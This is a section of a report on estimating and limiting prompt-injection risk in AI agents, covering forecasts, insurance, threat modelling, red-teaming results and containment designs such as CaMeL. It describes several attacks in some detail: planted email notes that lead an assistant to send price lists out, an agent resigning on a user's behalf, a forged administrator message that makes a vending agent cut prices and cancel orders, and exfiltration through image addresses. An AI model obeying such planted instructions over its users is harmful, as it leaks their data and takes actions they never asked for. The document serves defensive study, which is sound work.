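Estimates are more useful if somebody scores them later. Forecasting websites do this publicly, though most of their security questions are about attacks that use AI. The next table includes *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023), *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), and *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025).

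| Event | Forecasters | Final forecast | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major cyberattack that makes important use of a language model, before 2025 | 132 | 0.4% | No |
| A billion-dollar infrastructure disaster widely blamed on an AI cyberattack, before 2025 | 84 | 0.5% | No |
| A state's AI-enabled attack disrupts infrastructure in a G20 country, before July 2026 | 67 | 4% | No |

The forecasters were right each time, but this is weak evidence of skill because these were the last forecasts before each question closed, when there was almost no time left for the event to happen. Someone who answered 0% to everything would have had a perfect Brier score. A team that forecasts rare attacks has the same problem. If it gives each of 67 attacks a 1.5% chance, it should expect only about one to happen, so it will need many forecasts to tell whether its figures are too low. It can learn faster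 by also forecasting more common events, such as whether a red team will get past a particular filter this quarter.

Forecasts have also been too early. In Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), 43 forecasters estimated when an agent would first do significant real-world harm. Their median estimate was May 2024, but the question isn't due to be settled until January 2027.

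Two play-money markets on Manifold were more closely related to attacks on language models. While trading was open, *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* showed a 70% chance of an incident involving prompt injection in a working product. *Computer-use AI agent gets scammed / falls victim to a phishing attack* (2025) showed an 86% chance of an AI agent losing money or giving away login details in a scam.

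High probabilities like these depend on how the question defines the event. The prompt-injection question excluded leaked system prompts and required an effect on other users. The Amazon Q incident of July 2025 would be hard to judge by those rules, since the malicious instruction reached real users but, according to Amazon, never ran. RAND's question reduced this ambiguity by giving examples of disruption, such as an outage of at least two hours or losses above $1 million. A team can write its own questions in the same way, using wording from the evidence levels. For example, it could ask whether anyone will publish proof by December 2027 that a hostile email made a commercial assistant send out private files.

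Security specialists may not be better than skilled forecasters at estimating the probability of an attack that has no past cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 169 people on 38 questions about AI and other large risks. Specialists and people with proven forecasting records were about equally accurate overall. An internal panel could therefore include a good forecaster who has no professional stake in the threat.

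### How insurers handle the same problem

Insurers have to set a price or refuse the risk, even when they have few claims to learn from. For a $1 million loss, the rates in the earlier table for one company's email assistants would justify a yearly premium of $4,000 to $75,000, before the insurer's own costs. Given that range, it isn't surprising that some insurers now sell cover for AI risks while others exclude them.

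*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 26, fourteen offered cover specifically for AI, six were older types of policy, and six were actual or expected exclusions. For each combination, three people judged whether the policy covered the threat, excluded it, left coverage unclear or didn't address it.

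| Position | Examples |
|---|---|
| Some insurers advertise cover | A model that becomes less accurate over time, false answers, copyright claims, the response to a deepfake |
| Unclear under older policies | Prompt injection, a poisoned document store |
| Excluded by some policies | Any loss "arising out of generative artificial intelligence" |
| Difficult for ordinary insurance | The failure of one widely used model that harms many customers at once |

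Insurance coverage for prompt injection is unclear, partly because a standard cyber policy may cover "unauthorized access" to a computer system. When an outsider's email makes an assistant send out files, the assistant has permission to open them and the outsider may never have logged in, so a lawyer could argue for or against calling this unauthorized access. A poisoned document store might count as a break-in under one policy and as a professional mistake under another. Some newer AI policies cover errors by a model or agent in general, which could include the results of an injection.

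Leung and colleagues relied mainly on insurers' public descriptions rather than signed contracts or paid claims. They counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, so they regard their results as an upper limit on the cover available. The results are therefore useful for deciding what to ask insurers about, but not for predicting what an insurer would pay.

An insurer's exclusion isn't good evidence that an attack is likely, because insurers also avoid risks that could produce too many claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1.5% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, it can expect about 15 claims a year, or $15 million. If all the customers use the same model and a single flaw would hit them all, the expected loss is still $15 million a year, but the insurer has a 1.5% chance of losing $1 billion in one year. Leung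 and colleagues consider customers' dependence on a few models the only truly new problem for insurers.

They instead recommend adding security controls before looking for insurance when an agent combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. A company that already has cyber insurance can describe its assistant to the insurer and ask for a written answer on whether the policy would pay if a planted instruction made the assistant send out files. If the answer is no or unclear, the company should assume it would bear the loss itself.

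## Finding the attack before attackers do

A company that would bear the loss from an attack can find out whether the attack works. The earlier estimate for an email assistant included the chance that the model follows the planted instructions, which the experts put at 2.5% to 40%. The company can narrow that range by sending its own assistant test emails and counting the results. The tests can also produce an example of the attack working, which the public record lacks, but they can't measure how likely criminals are to try it.

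### Drawing the system

Before testing, a team needs to work out where an attack could enter and what it could reach, a process called threat modelling. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, organises this process around four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough.

Suppose a security team is examining an assistant that handles a sales manager's email and keeps notes between sessions, such as "prefers short replies". The assistant can search the mailbox, open files, send email and save new notes. The team lists everything the model reads and who could have written it.

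| What the model reads | Who can put text there | What could follow if the model obeyed it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's requests | The manager | Normal work |
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | The assistant sends out files or saves a false note |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone, if the program adds them automatically | The same |
| Saved notes | The assistant, after reading any of the above | An instruction takes effect in later sessions |

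Teams are most likely to get the last row wrong, because the notes are stored inside the company's own system and a conventional diagram would mark them as trusted. But if the assistant can save a note while reading a stranger's email, the stranger can in effect write to the notes. When the model reads the note a week later, the sender's address may be gone and the text may look like something the manager wanted.

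The third column doesn't depend on precedents, because the team assumes that the model obeys the attacker's instructions and then works out the consequences. The team doesn't need to know what wording would work. For this assistant, one of the worst outcomes is a planted note telling it to copy every new price list to an outside address. The manager could delete the original email and still lose the price lists, because the note would remain.

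### What the usual methods miss

STRIDE, a checklist developed at Microsoft, names six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It works reasonably well on the saved notes. Considering tampering leads the team to the planted note. Repudiation means that someone can deny an action because nobody recorded it, and considering it leads the team to ask whether the logs show which email produced each note.

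Teams usually apply STRIDE at trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, objects that an agent's boundaries depend on what the model does while running. An email becomes more than information when the model treats it as an instruction, and the diagram can't show when that will happen. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) adds that neither STRIDE nor OWASP's lists can follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. Both sources promote MAESTRO, a newer method that examines an agent layer by layer, so they have a reason to stress the gaps in older methods. Still, their criticism applies to the planted note, which enters in one session and does its damage in another.

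Attack trees are better at following a chain of events. The analyst puts the feared outcome at the top, then breaks it down into the steps an attacker must complete and the possible routes for each step. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) rates each route as low, moderate or high by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill the route requires, then allowing for existing defences. This method doesn't need a record of past incidents. Each step gets the rating of its easiest route, and the whole attack gets the rating of its hardest step because every step has to succeed.

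For the sales assistant, the ratings might look like this:

| Step | Easiest route | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Plant the note | Text in an email | High (3) |
| Have the model act on it later | The manager asks for help with a price list | Moderate (2) |
| Send the price list out | An ordinary email | High (3) |

The overall likelihood is moderate (2). If losing the price lists would do serious damage (3), the risk is 2 × 3 = 6 out of 9, which counts as high.

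Van hamme and colleagues applied the method to OpenClaw, an agent that a developer used to answer customer support emails. In one tree, a malicious customer sends an email that makes the agent reveal other customers' records. Running the agent's commands in a sealed container with no network access closed one route. A team that tested only that route would have wrongly concluded that the records were safe, but the risk stayed at 9 because the agent could still send them by email or put them in the address of an image.

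The scoring rule ignores the number of routes to a step. If a step has three independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 66%, but the rule gives the step the same rating as if it had only one. More seriously, a tree contains only the branches somebody thought of. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that a tree's completeness depends on the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues consulted, and neither helps much with a new kind of attack.

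OWASP's guide can suggest some of the missing branches. It names memory and tools as two key ways to attack an agent, which would lead a team to the saved notes. It also describes the "confused deputy", a program with more permissions than the person giving it orders. A separate list, the agentic top ten from OWASP (2025), includes memory poisoning. OWASP says the entries "are not theoretical risks" but the experience of early users. This makes the list credible, but also weakest on attacks that nobody has met yet.

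A team with only an afternoon should probably use it to make the table of what the model reads and draw one attack tree for the worst outcome in that table. The lists are most useful afterwards, for checking whether the team forgot anything.

### Turning the diagram into tests

Each route on the tree can become a test. For the planted note, the team sets up a separate mailbox with invented price lists and an outside address that it controls. A tester sends the email and asks the assistant to summarise the inbox. The tester then starts a new session and asks for help with a price list, because a test that ended after the first session would miss the attack. The attack has worked if an invented price list arrives at the outside address. The team should also run the same requests without the email. It needs permission from whoever owns the systems involved, which may include the model's provider.

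An observable result, such as a file arriving where the attack was meant to send it, is better evidence that the attack worked than another model's opinion. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks can fool automated judges too, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

Cunningham and Dotter describe ready-made playbooks that MITRE is preparing for attack emulation, in which defenders repeat an attacker's known behaviour step by step. The first scenarios cover prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The code uses Ansible, a tool that sets up computers automatically, and lets a team choose which model to test. In May 2026 MITRE planned to publish the code and add plug-ins for Caldera, its software for running emulated attacks. A small team could then repeat the same test after every update. Because a playbook copies known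 behaviour, it is better at catching an old weakness that has returned than at finding a new one.

Finding new attacks takes people or programs that can improvise. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google uses both. Human red teams simulate attacks based on realistic users, while software generates and refines payloads. Google also pays outside researchers for new attacks, lets some of them try unreleased features, and collects published attacks.

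Google staff reproduce each new attack, check for duplicates and add it to a central catalogue. A system called Simula then generates variants of the attack. Google uses some of these variants to retrain its defences and keeps others for testing. It runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each defence to measure how much that defence contributes.

Gavish writes that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but doesn't give the rates. The article's only figure, a 75% boost to synthetic data generation, measures how much test material Google produces rather than how safe Workspace is. Variants also tend to resemble the attacks they came from. Even so, a much smaller company could keep a similar catalogue and compare results with and without each defence, using little more than a spreadsheet and a test account.

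### Training a program to attack

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) described a more ambitious search. Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries different actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward.

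OpenAI's attacking model writes a prompt injection and sends it to a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent on the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses that record to revise the injection, and can do this several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's full reasoning to outsiders, so its attacking model has an advantage over criminals.

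In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead. OpenAI says its attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

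This is good evidence that automated search can find an attack before criminals use it, but weaker evidence that the update made Atlas much safer, because OpenAI didn't publish success rates from before and after the update.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, describes an attacker model trained through self-play against several defending models that learned at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task, so they couldn't do well by refusing everything. The accompanying paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), *GPT-Red*, explains that attackers trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow set of tricks. GPT-Red also had to stay within realistic limits. For example, it could change a search result but not the search tool itself.

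In a copy of a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers. Wallace and colleagues caution that this result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or types of attack that it would miss.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then sent the real agent a message that appeared to come from an administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

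OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4% in the competition scenarios and to 0.05% in direct prompt injection, but GPT-5.6 had trained against this attacker's methods. When Wallace and colleagues held back the strongest attacks and some entire types of task from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test. GPT-Red has also had less training on attacks that use images or several turns of conversation, so it may have explored those less thoroughly.

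In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports using more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to one A100 chip running for about 80 years, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. Few companies could pay for a search on this scale. A company that buys a model can benefit from its provider's testing, but it still has to test the parts the provider has never seen, such as its own document store and the permissions it gives its agents.

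### Why one clean test proves little

Suppose an injection has a 1% chance of working each time. A tester who tries it once will almost certainly see it fail. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
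| 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

The last row uses GPT-5.6's failure rate against GPT-Red's direct injections. That rate is an average over many different attacks, so the calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows that even a very low rate can matter for a product that millions of people use.

The rule of three, applied earlier to years without an attack, also applies to failed test attempts. After 100 attempts with no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is about 3%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A team that wants to rule out a 1% success rate needs about 300 attempts with no successes, and the result covers only attacks like those it tried.

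Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same ineffective text 100 times may achieve nothing, and a company might block the sender after the tenth email. But an attacker who sees the results can improve. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers who learned from each reply succeeded more often than those who made the same number of independent attempts. Criminals can often get this feedback without alerting the victim by subscribing to the same product and practising on their own account.

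Sometimes a test finds no successful attacks because the attack software didn't work. *RAISED* (2026) describes a method of training models to resist injections and tests it with a program that learns from its successes. For most combinations of model and defence, the program had no successes to learn from. The paper doesn't report this as a sign of strength, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A team can check for this problem by first running its attacker against a system with no defences. If the attacker can't break that system either, its failure against the defended system shows very little.

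### Defences that failed when attackers adapted

Many published defences have passed only tests that reuse a fixed list of known attacks. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against attackers who could adapt. Their automated attackers proposed an injection, scored the result, kept the best versions and tried again. The group also held a contest with more than 500 people.

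In their original evaluations, most of the 12 defences let almost no attacks succeed. The adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The next table includes three of these defences and a later result from *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates adaptive attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Tested by |
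|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to detect injections | 0% | 28% | *AutoDojo* |

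Nasr and colleagues also tested PIGuard, and their attacks succeeded 71% of the time. The two adaptive results aren't directly comparable because the set-ups differed. Still, a buyer who saw only the 0% would have a very poor idea of what the product could withstand.

These rates don't predict how often criminals will succeed, because the researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in the tests of detectors, let them see how confident the detector was. They wanted to find out whether anyone could break the defence, however much effort it took. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, which, judging by the web scans, make up most attacks now in circulation.

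On a selected set of scenarios in this study, the human participants together broke all of them, while the automated search broke 69%. Nine months later, GPT-Red had a large lead over humans. The difference may partly be because GPT-Red is a stronger attacker, but the two studies also measured success differently. Nasr and colleagues counted a scenario as broken if any participant broke it, whereas Wallace and colleagues compared average success rates.

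Later studies have mostly confirmed that fixed tests make defences look too good. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the highest attack success rate against each defence. On one small model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that researchers have done only limited adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents.

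Defences outside the model have done better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 attacks on nine defensive set-ups protecting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. But finding a known password is much easier for a filter than recognising that a normal-looking email is going to the wrong person. *AutoDojo* also found that some defences built into the surrounding system gave real protection. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) still described it as unknown whether controls on an agent's actions would hold against a strong adaptive attacker.

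By autumn 2026, human attacks from the best-known public competition had almost stopped working on the newest Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested whether this meant the problem was solved. Their attacker consists of 16 agents in eight teams, which share notes and can see one another's best attempts. The agents get up to 320 tries in total at each of 100 scenarios. The goal is always a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user is booking a lesson. The test therefore measures whether a model can ignore a stranger's instruction, rather than whether it can recognise an obviously harmful one.

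The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the attack in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after all 320. Three open-weight models, including Kimi K3, withstood it in 1%. Google DeepMind, where the researchers work, switched off Gemini's external protections for these tests, so a complete product should do better.

The choice of attacking model made a large difference. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon withstood it in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 tries. When the attacker was another copy of Gemini 4 Argon, it failed in 13 scenarios. A team that tested with last year's model could therefore get a perfect score and still be vulnerable to an attacker using this year's. Teams should record the date and describe the attacker with each test result, and repeat their tests when a much stronger model becomes available, even if nothing in their own system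 has changed.

### Bug bounties and what they exclude

Outside researchers can find attacks that a company's own testers miss, but they need somewhere to report them. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 40% ran bug bounties, but 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability. Only 18% mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

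The next table shows how often those policies accepted or excluded some of the main types.

| Type of report | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False answers ("hallucination") | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and most companies' policies don't mention AI vulnerabilities. Such companies may still act on a report. For example, the policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, didn't mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The study covers policies up to August 2025, so some will have changed.

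Companies most often excluded a type of problem because it had no demonstrable effect on security or because they considered the behaviour normal for a language model. Others said they couldn't reproduce such problems reliably or fix them directly. Excluding problems that can't be fixed directly is understandable for a company that pays for each fix, but it gives researchers less incentive to look for the weaknesses that are hardest to remove.

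Researchers can improve the chance that a report is accepted by showing what the attack does. "An outsider's email made the assistant send me another customer's file" describes a breach more clearly than "the model ignored its system prompt", which sounds like normal misbehaviour. It also helps to know which company is responsible for the flaw, since many applications run on another company's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that application makers either pass reports on or say which models they use. A company buying an assistant should ask which of these the maker does before signing the contract, because the answer may affect how quickly a flaw is dealt with after it is discovered.

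### Whether publishing an attack helps criminals

Publishing an attack could give criminals a method they would otherwise have had to develop. The quick attacks on VulnCheck's medical-records decoys showed that this risk is real, and a prompt injection can be even easier to copy.

Nasr and colleagues reply that keeping their results secret would be more dangerous, because companies would go on relying on defences that only appear to work. Their findings support this, since anyone who had chosen a defence from the original reports would have expected almost no attacks to succeed. Google also found little sign in its web scans that attackers were copying published prompts.

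Secrecy also makes it harder to check defences. Kurakin and colleagues report that most researchers who build adaptive attackers don't release them, for fear of misuse. The only public one the team could reproduce broke 2 of 80 scenarios, while the team's own broke 6, with at most 25 tries at each scenario. A company that tested its product with the public tool could easily overestimate the product's safety. OpenAI has also kept GPT-Red private, which keeps a powerful attacker away from criminals but prevents outsiders from using it to test other companies' products.

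Researchers can avoid much of this conflict by publishing how an attack works in general and how often it succeeded, while giving the exact attack text only to the affected company until it has a fix. Researchers handled EchoLeak in roughly this way, and it became public only after Microsoft had deployed its fix.

Waiting for a fix before publishing works less well when the weakness may never have one. If a researcher shows that a whole class of assistants will save a stranger's instructions as notes, no single company can fix the problem, and other users won't know about it if the researcher stays silent. The researcher should warn the main providers, set a publication date, and then publish the general finding without the payload. A company that finds such a flaw in its own assistant can restrict the feature the same day, before deciding whom else to tell.

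## Limiting the damage of an attack nobody predicted

A company can limit the damage from an attack it didn't predict by restricting what the model can reach or do. Security engineers call this containment. It is useful because red teams find only the attacks they think to try, and adaptive attackers have broken most of the filters that researchers tested.

### Why prompt injection has no complete fix

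Parameterised queries stop SQL injection, and some processors label areas of memory by purpose to stop a similar attack on ordinary programs. David C argues that language models have no equivalent defence. Developers can train a model to favour their instructions, mark text that came from strangers, or scan for suspicious phrases, but these methods all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the model doesn't inherently make. Attackers can also rephrase an instruction in endless ways, so a list of forbidden phrases will always miss some.

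This argument is about how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a secure future model. Models have become much harder to fool, but even the most resistant one in Google DeepMind's tests failed in about a third of scenarios. Willison, in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, calls even a filter that catches 99% of attacks "effectively worthless", because a determined attacker needs only one attack to succeed.

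David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can always trick into misusing its authority. Designers should therefore limit that authority with ordinary code, which applies the same rule every time. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task. OWASP's 2026 list, as quoted by HackerDNA, similarly advises developers to build the system so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks".

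### Cutting the worst case

The oldest way to limit the damage is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of a whole database, the result is a log entry rather than a breach.

Suppose a support agent can read a million customer records, and each stolen record would cost the company $100. The worst case is a loss of $100 million. If the agent can open only the record of the customer it is helping, the worst case in one conversation is $100. For an attack that takes everything within reach:

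expected loss = chance of attack × records within reach × cost per record

| Yearly chance of one such attack | Expected loss with a million records | Expected loss with one record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $400,000 | $0.40 |
| 7.5% | $7.5 million | $7.50 |
| 50% | $50 million | $50 |

The two lowest probabilities are the ends of the range estimated earlier for one company's email assistants. The team may never learn which is more accurate, but restricting access cuts the expected loss a millionfold in either case.

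The reduction is smaller if the attacker can repeat the attack. Suppose an agent serves 500 customers a day, and someone plants an instruction in a help article that the agent reads in every conversation. The attacker could collect 500 records a day, or 15,000 in a month. A team should therefore calculate the worst case over the time it would need to notice the attack.

The limit also has to come from outside the model. If the agent chooses which customer number to send to the database, a prompt injection can make it send another customer's number. The software should take the number from the customer's login, and the database should refuse requests for any other customer's records.

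OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) applies the same principle to passwords and access keys. It recommends credentials that work for one task and expire soon afterwards. In the Cline incident, a stolen key let somebody publish an altered release. A key that worked only during an approved release would have been much less useful to the thief. OpenAI also warns that stopping an agent doesn't necessarily cancel the credentials it has already passed to other services, so a team needs a way to stop the agent and cancel those credentials too.

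An update may give a connection that only reads data the ability to change it, even if nobody decided to expand its access. OpenAI recommends blocking new abilities like this until the connection's owner has reviewed them.

### Removing one of three abilities

Tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Willison's warning about EchoLeak concerned agents that can read private data, read text from strangers and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents an outsider's text from making the agent steal private data. Upwind, a cloud-security company, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub's MCP server and Slack AI among the products where Willison has documented exploits.

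Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

The last property is broader than Willison's, because it includes deleting a file as well as sending one. An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta illustrates the choices with an email assistant. Most of the weaknesses in the next table are additions to Meta's example.

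| What the team restricts | How the assistant changes | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads email only from trusted senders | A trusted sender may forward a stranger's text |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without real data | It can't help with the user's real inbox |
| Outside action | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The person may approve a draft without reading it |

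Teams can easily miscount the properties. EchoLeak sent data out through an image that the employee's program loaded automatically, so an assistant without an email tool may still be able to communicate with the outside. The rule applies to one session at a time, so a team also has to count notes saved from an earlier session as untrustworthy input if the assistant may have written them after reading a stranger's email.

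An agent's abilities can also change partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the web first, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. David C relays a simpler rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads a text, its privileges should drop to those of the person who wrote it. An assistant that had just read a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do.

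### Separating reading from acting

Many useful agents need all three abilities. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that give up some flexibility to make attacks harder or impossible. They share the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it.

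| Design | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list by influencing the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a false answer about that document |
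| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing untrusted text, and another reads the text without having tools | Tamper with the text that the reading model produces |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the untrusted text | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the database query made from the prompt |

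For example, suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their manager. Under "plan, then execute", the assistant commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the manager's address. A malicious calendar invitation can't add a recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

A fixed plan gives much less protection if its tools are powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits to using only a search command and a move command, but an injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

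They judged the lost usefulness case by case rather than measuring it. They expected an email assistant to lose little, because the order of its actions rarely depends on what a stranger wrote. A database assistant would lose more, because it can't tell whether it has enough data to answer the question if no model may read the query results.

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that general-purpose agents must be able to revise their plans to remain useful. But if an agent revises its plan based on untrusted text, an attacker has another chance to influence it. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a compromise in which one agent explores the untrusted material and passes only short hints to the agent that acts. In tests, this design preserved much of the original agent's usefulness and substantially reduced successful attacks, but it offers no formal guarantee.

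### What CaMeL protects and what it costs

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It combines the dual-LLM design with a written program. For example, a user might ask it to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague.

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to find the notes, summarise them and send the summary to the colleague.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
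3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
4. The software labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against the company's rules. It might refuse to send private notes to someone who isn't allowed to read them.

An instruction hidden in the notes can't reach the planning model. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the instruction can only alter a value the program is handling, such as the text of the summary.

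In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on a simulated banking assistant with 16 tasks and nine attacks, and compared it with Randori, an agent they had built. The next table shows their results with GPT-5.2 for the attack runs that finished.

| Agent | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without the data rules | 67% | 1 of 240 |
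| CaMeL with the data rules | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | 75% | 2 of 432 |

The rules blocked every attack but also many legitimate payments and transfers. With the rules on, the model completed 38% of tasks. The test was so small that the 95% interval around this figure extends about 27 points each way. A second model also completed 38%.

In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack required an action that a sensible plan would never contain. The fixed plan generally stopped these attacks without the data rules. A team worried about lost usefulness could therefore start with the fixed plan and add data rules only for its most sensitive tools.

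Randori tests its program on invented data before running it on the real account. Its planning model can also approve certain outside data in advance, which makes more tasks possible. Both successful attacks exploited this advance approval. The user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels show that the file came from outside, but not whether the bill in it is genuine.

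Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. CaMeL marks a value as secret if the program changes it because of a secret, but not if the program leaves it unchanged for the same reason. Someone could use such a value to find out whether a customer's balance was above a certain amount.

Protecting each agent separately isn't always enough when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants and another sent messages. Every agent ran the CaMeL defense. When the user asked for a summary on Slack, an instruction in the database reached the messaging agent as part of its orders, and that agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. To prevent this, the researchers sent instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels.

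They then tested the designs on five models with a benchmark's standard attacks. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against the newer GPT-5.5. That doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is safe without containment, because the attacks didn't adapt to their target.

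On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. These losses may continue to shrink as models get better at planning. However, the tests left out the data rules, which caused the largest loss in the banking test. One of the researchers also helped design CaMeL.

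Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen lose more performance, because the planning model has to prepare for windows and buttons it can't see. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports keeping up to 57% of the performance of leading models. For that figure, a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the same agent completed 28% of those tasks.

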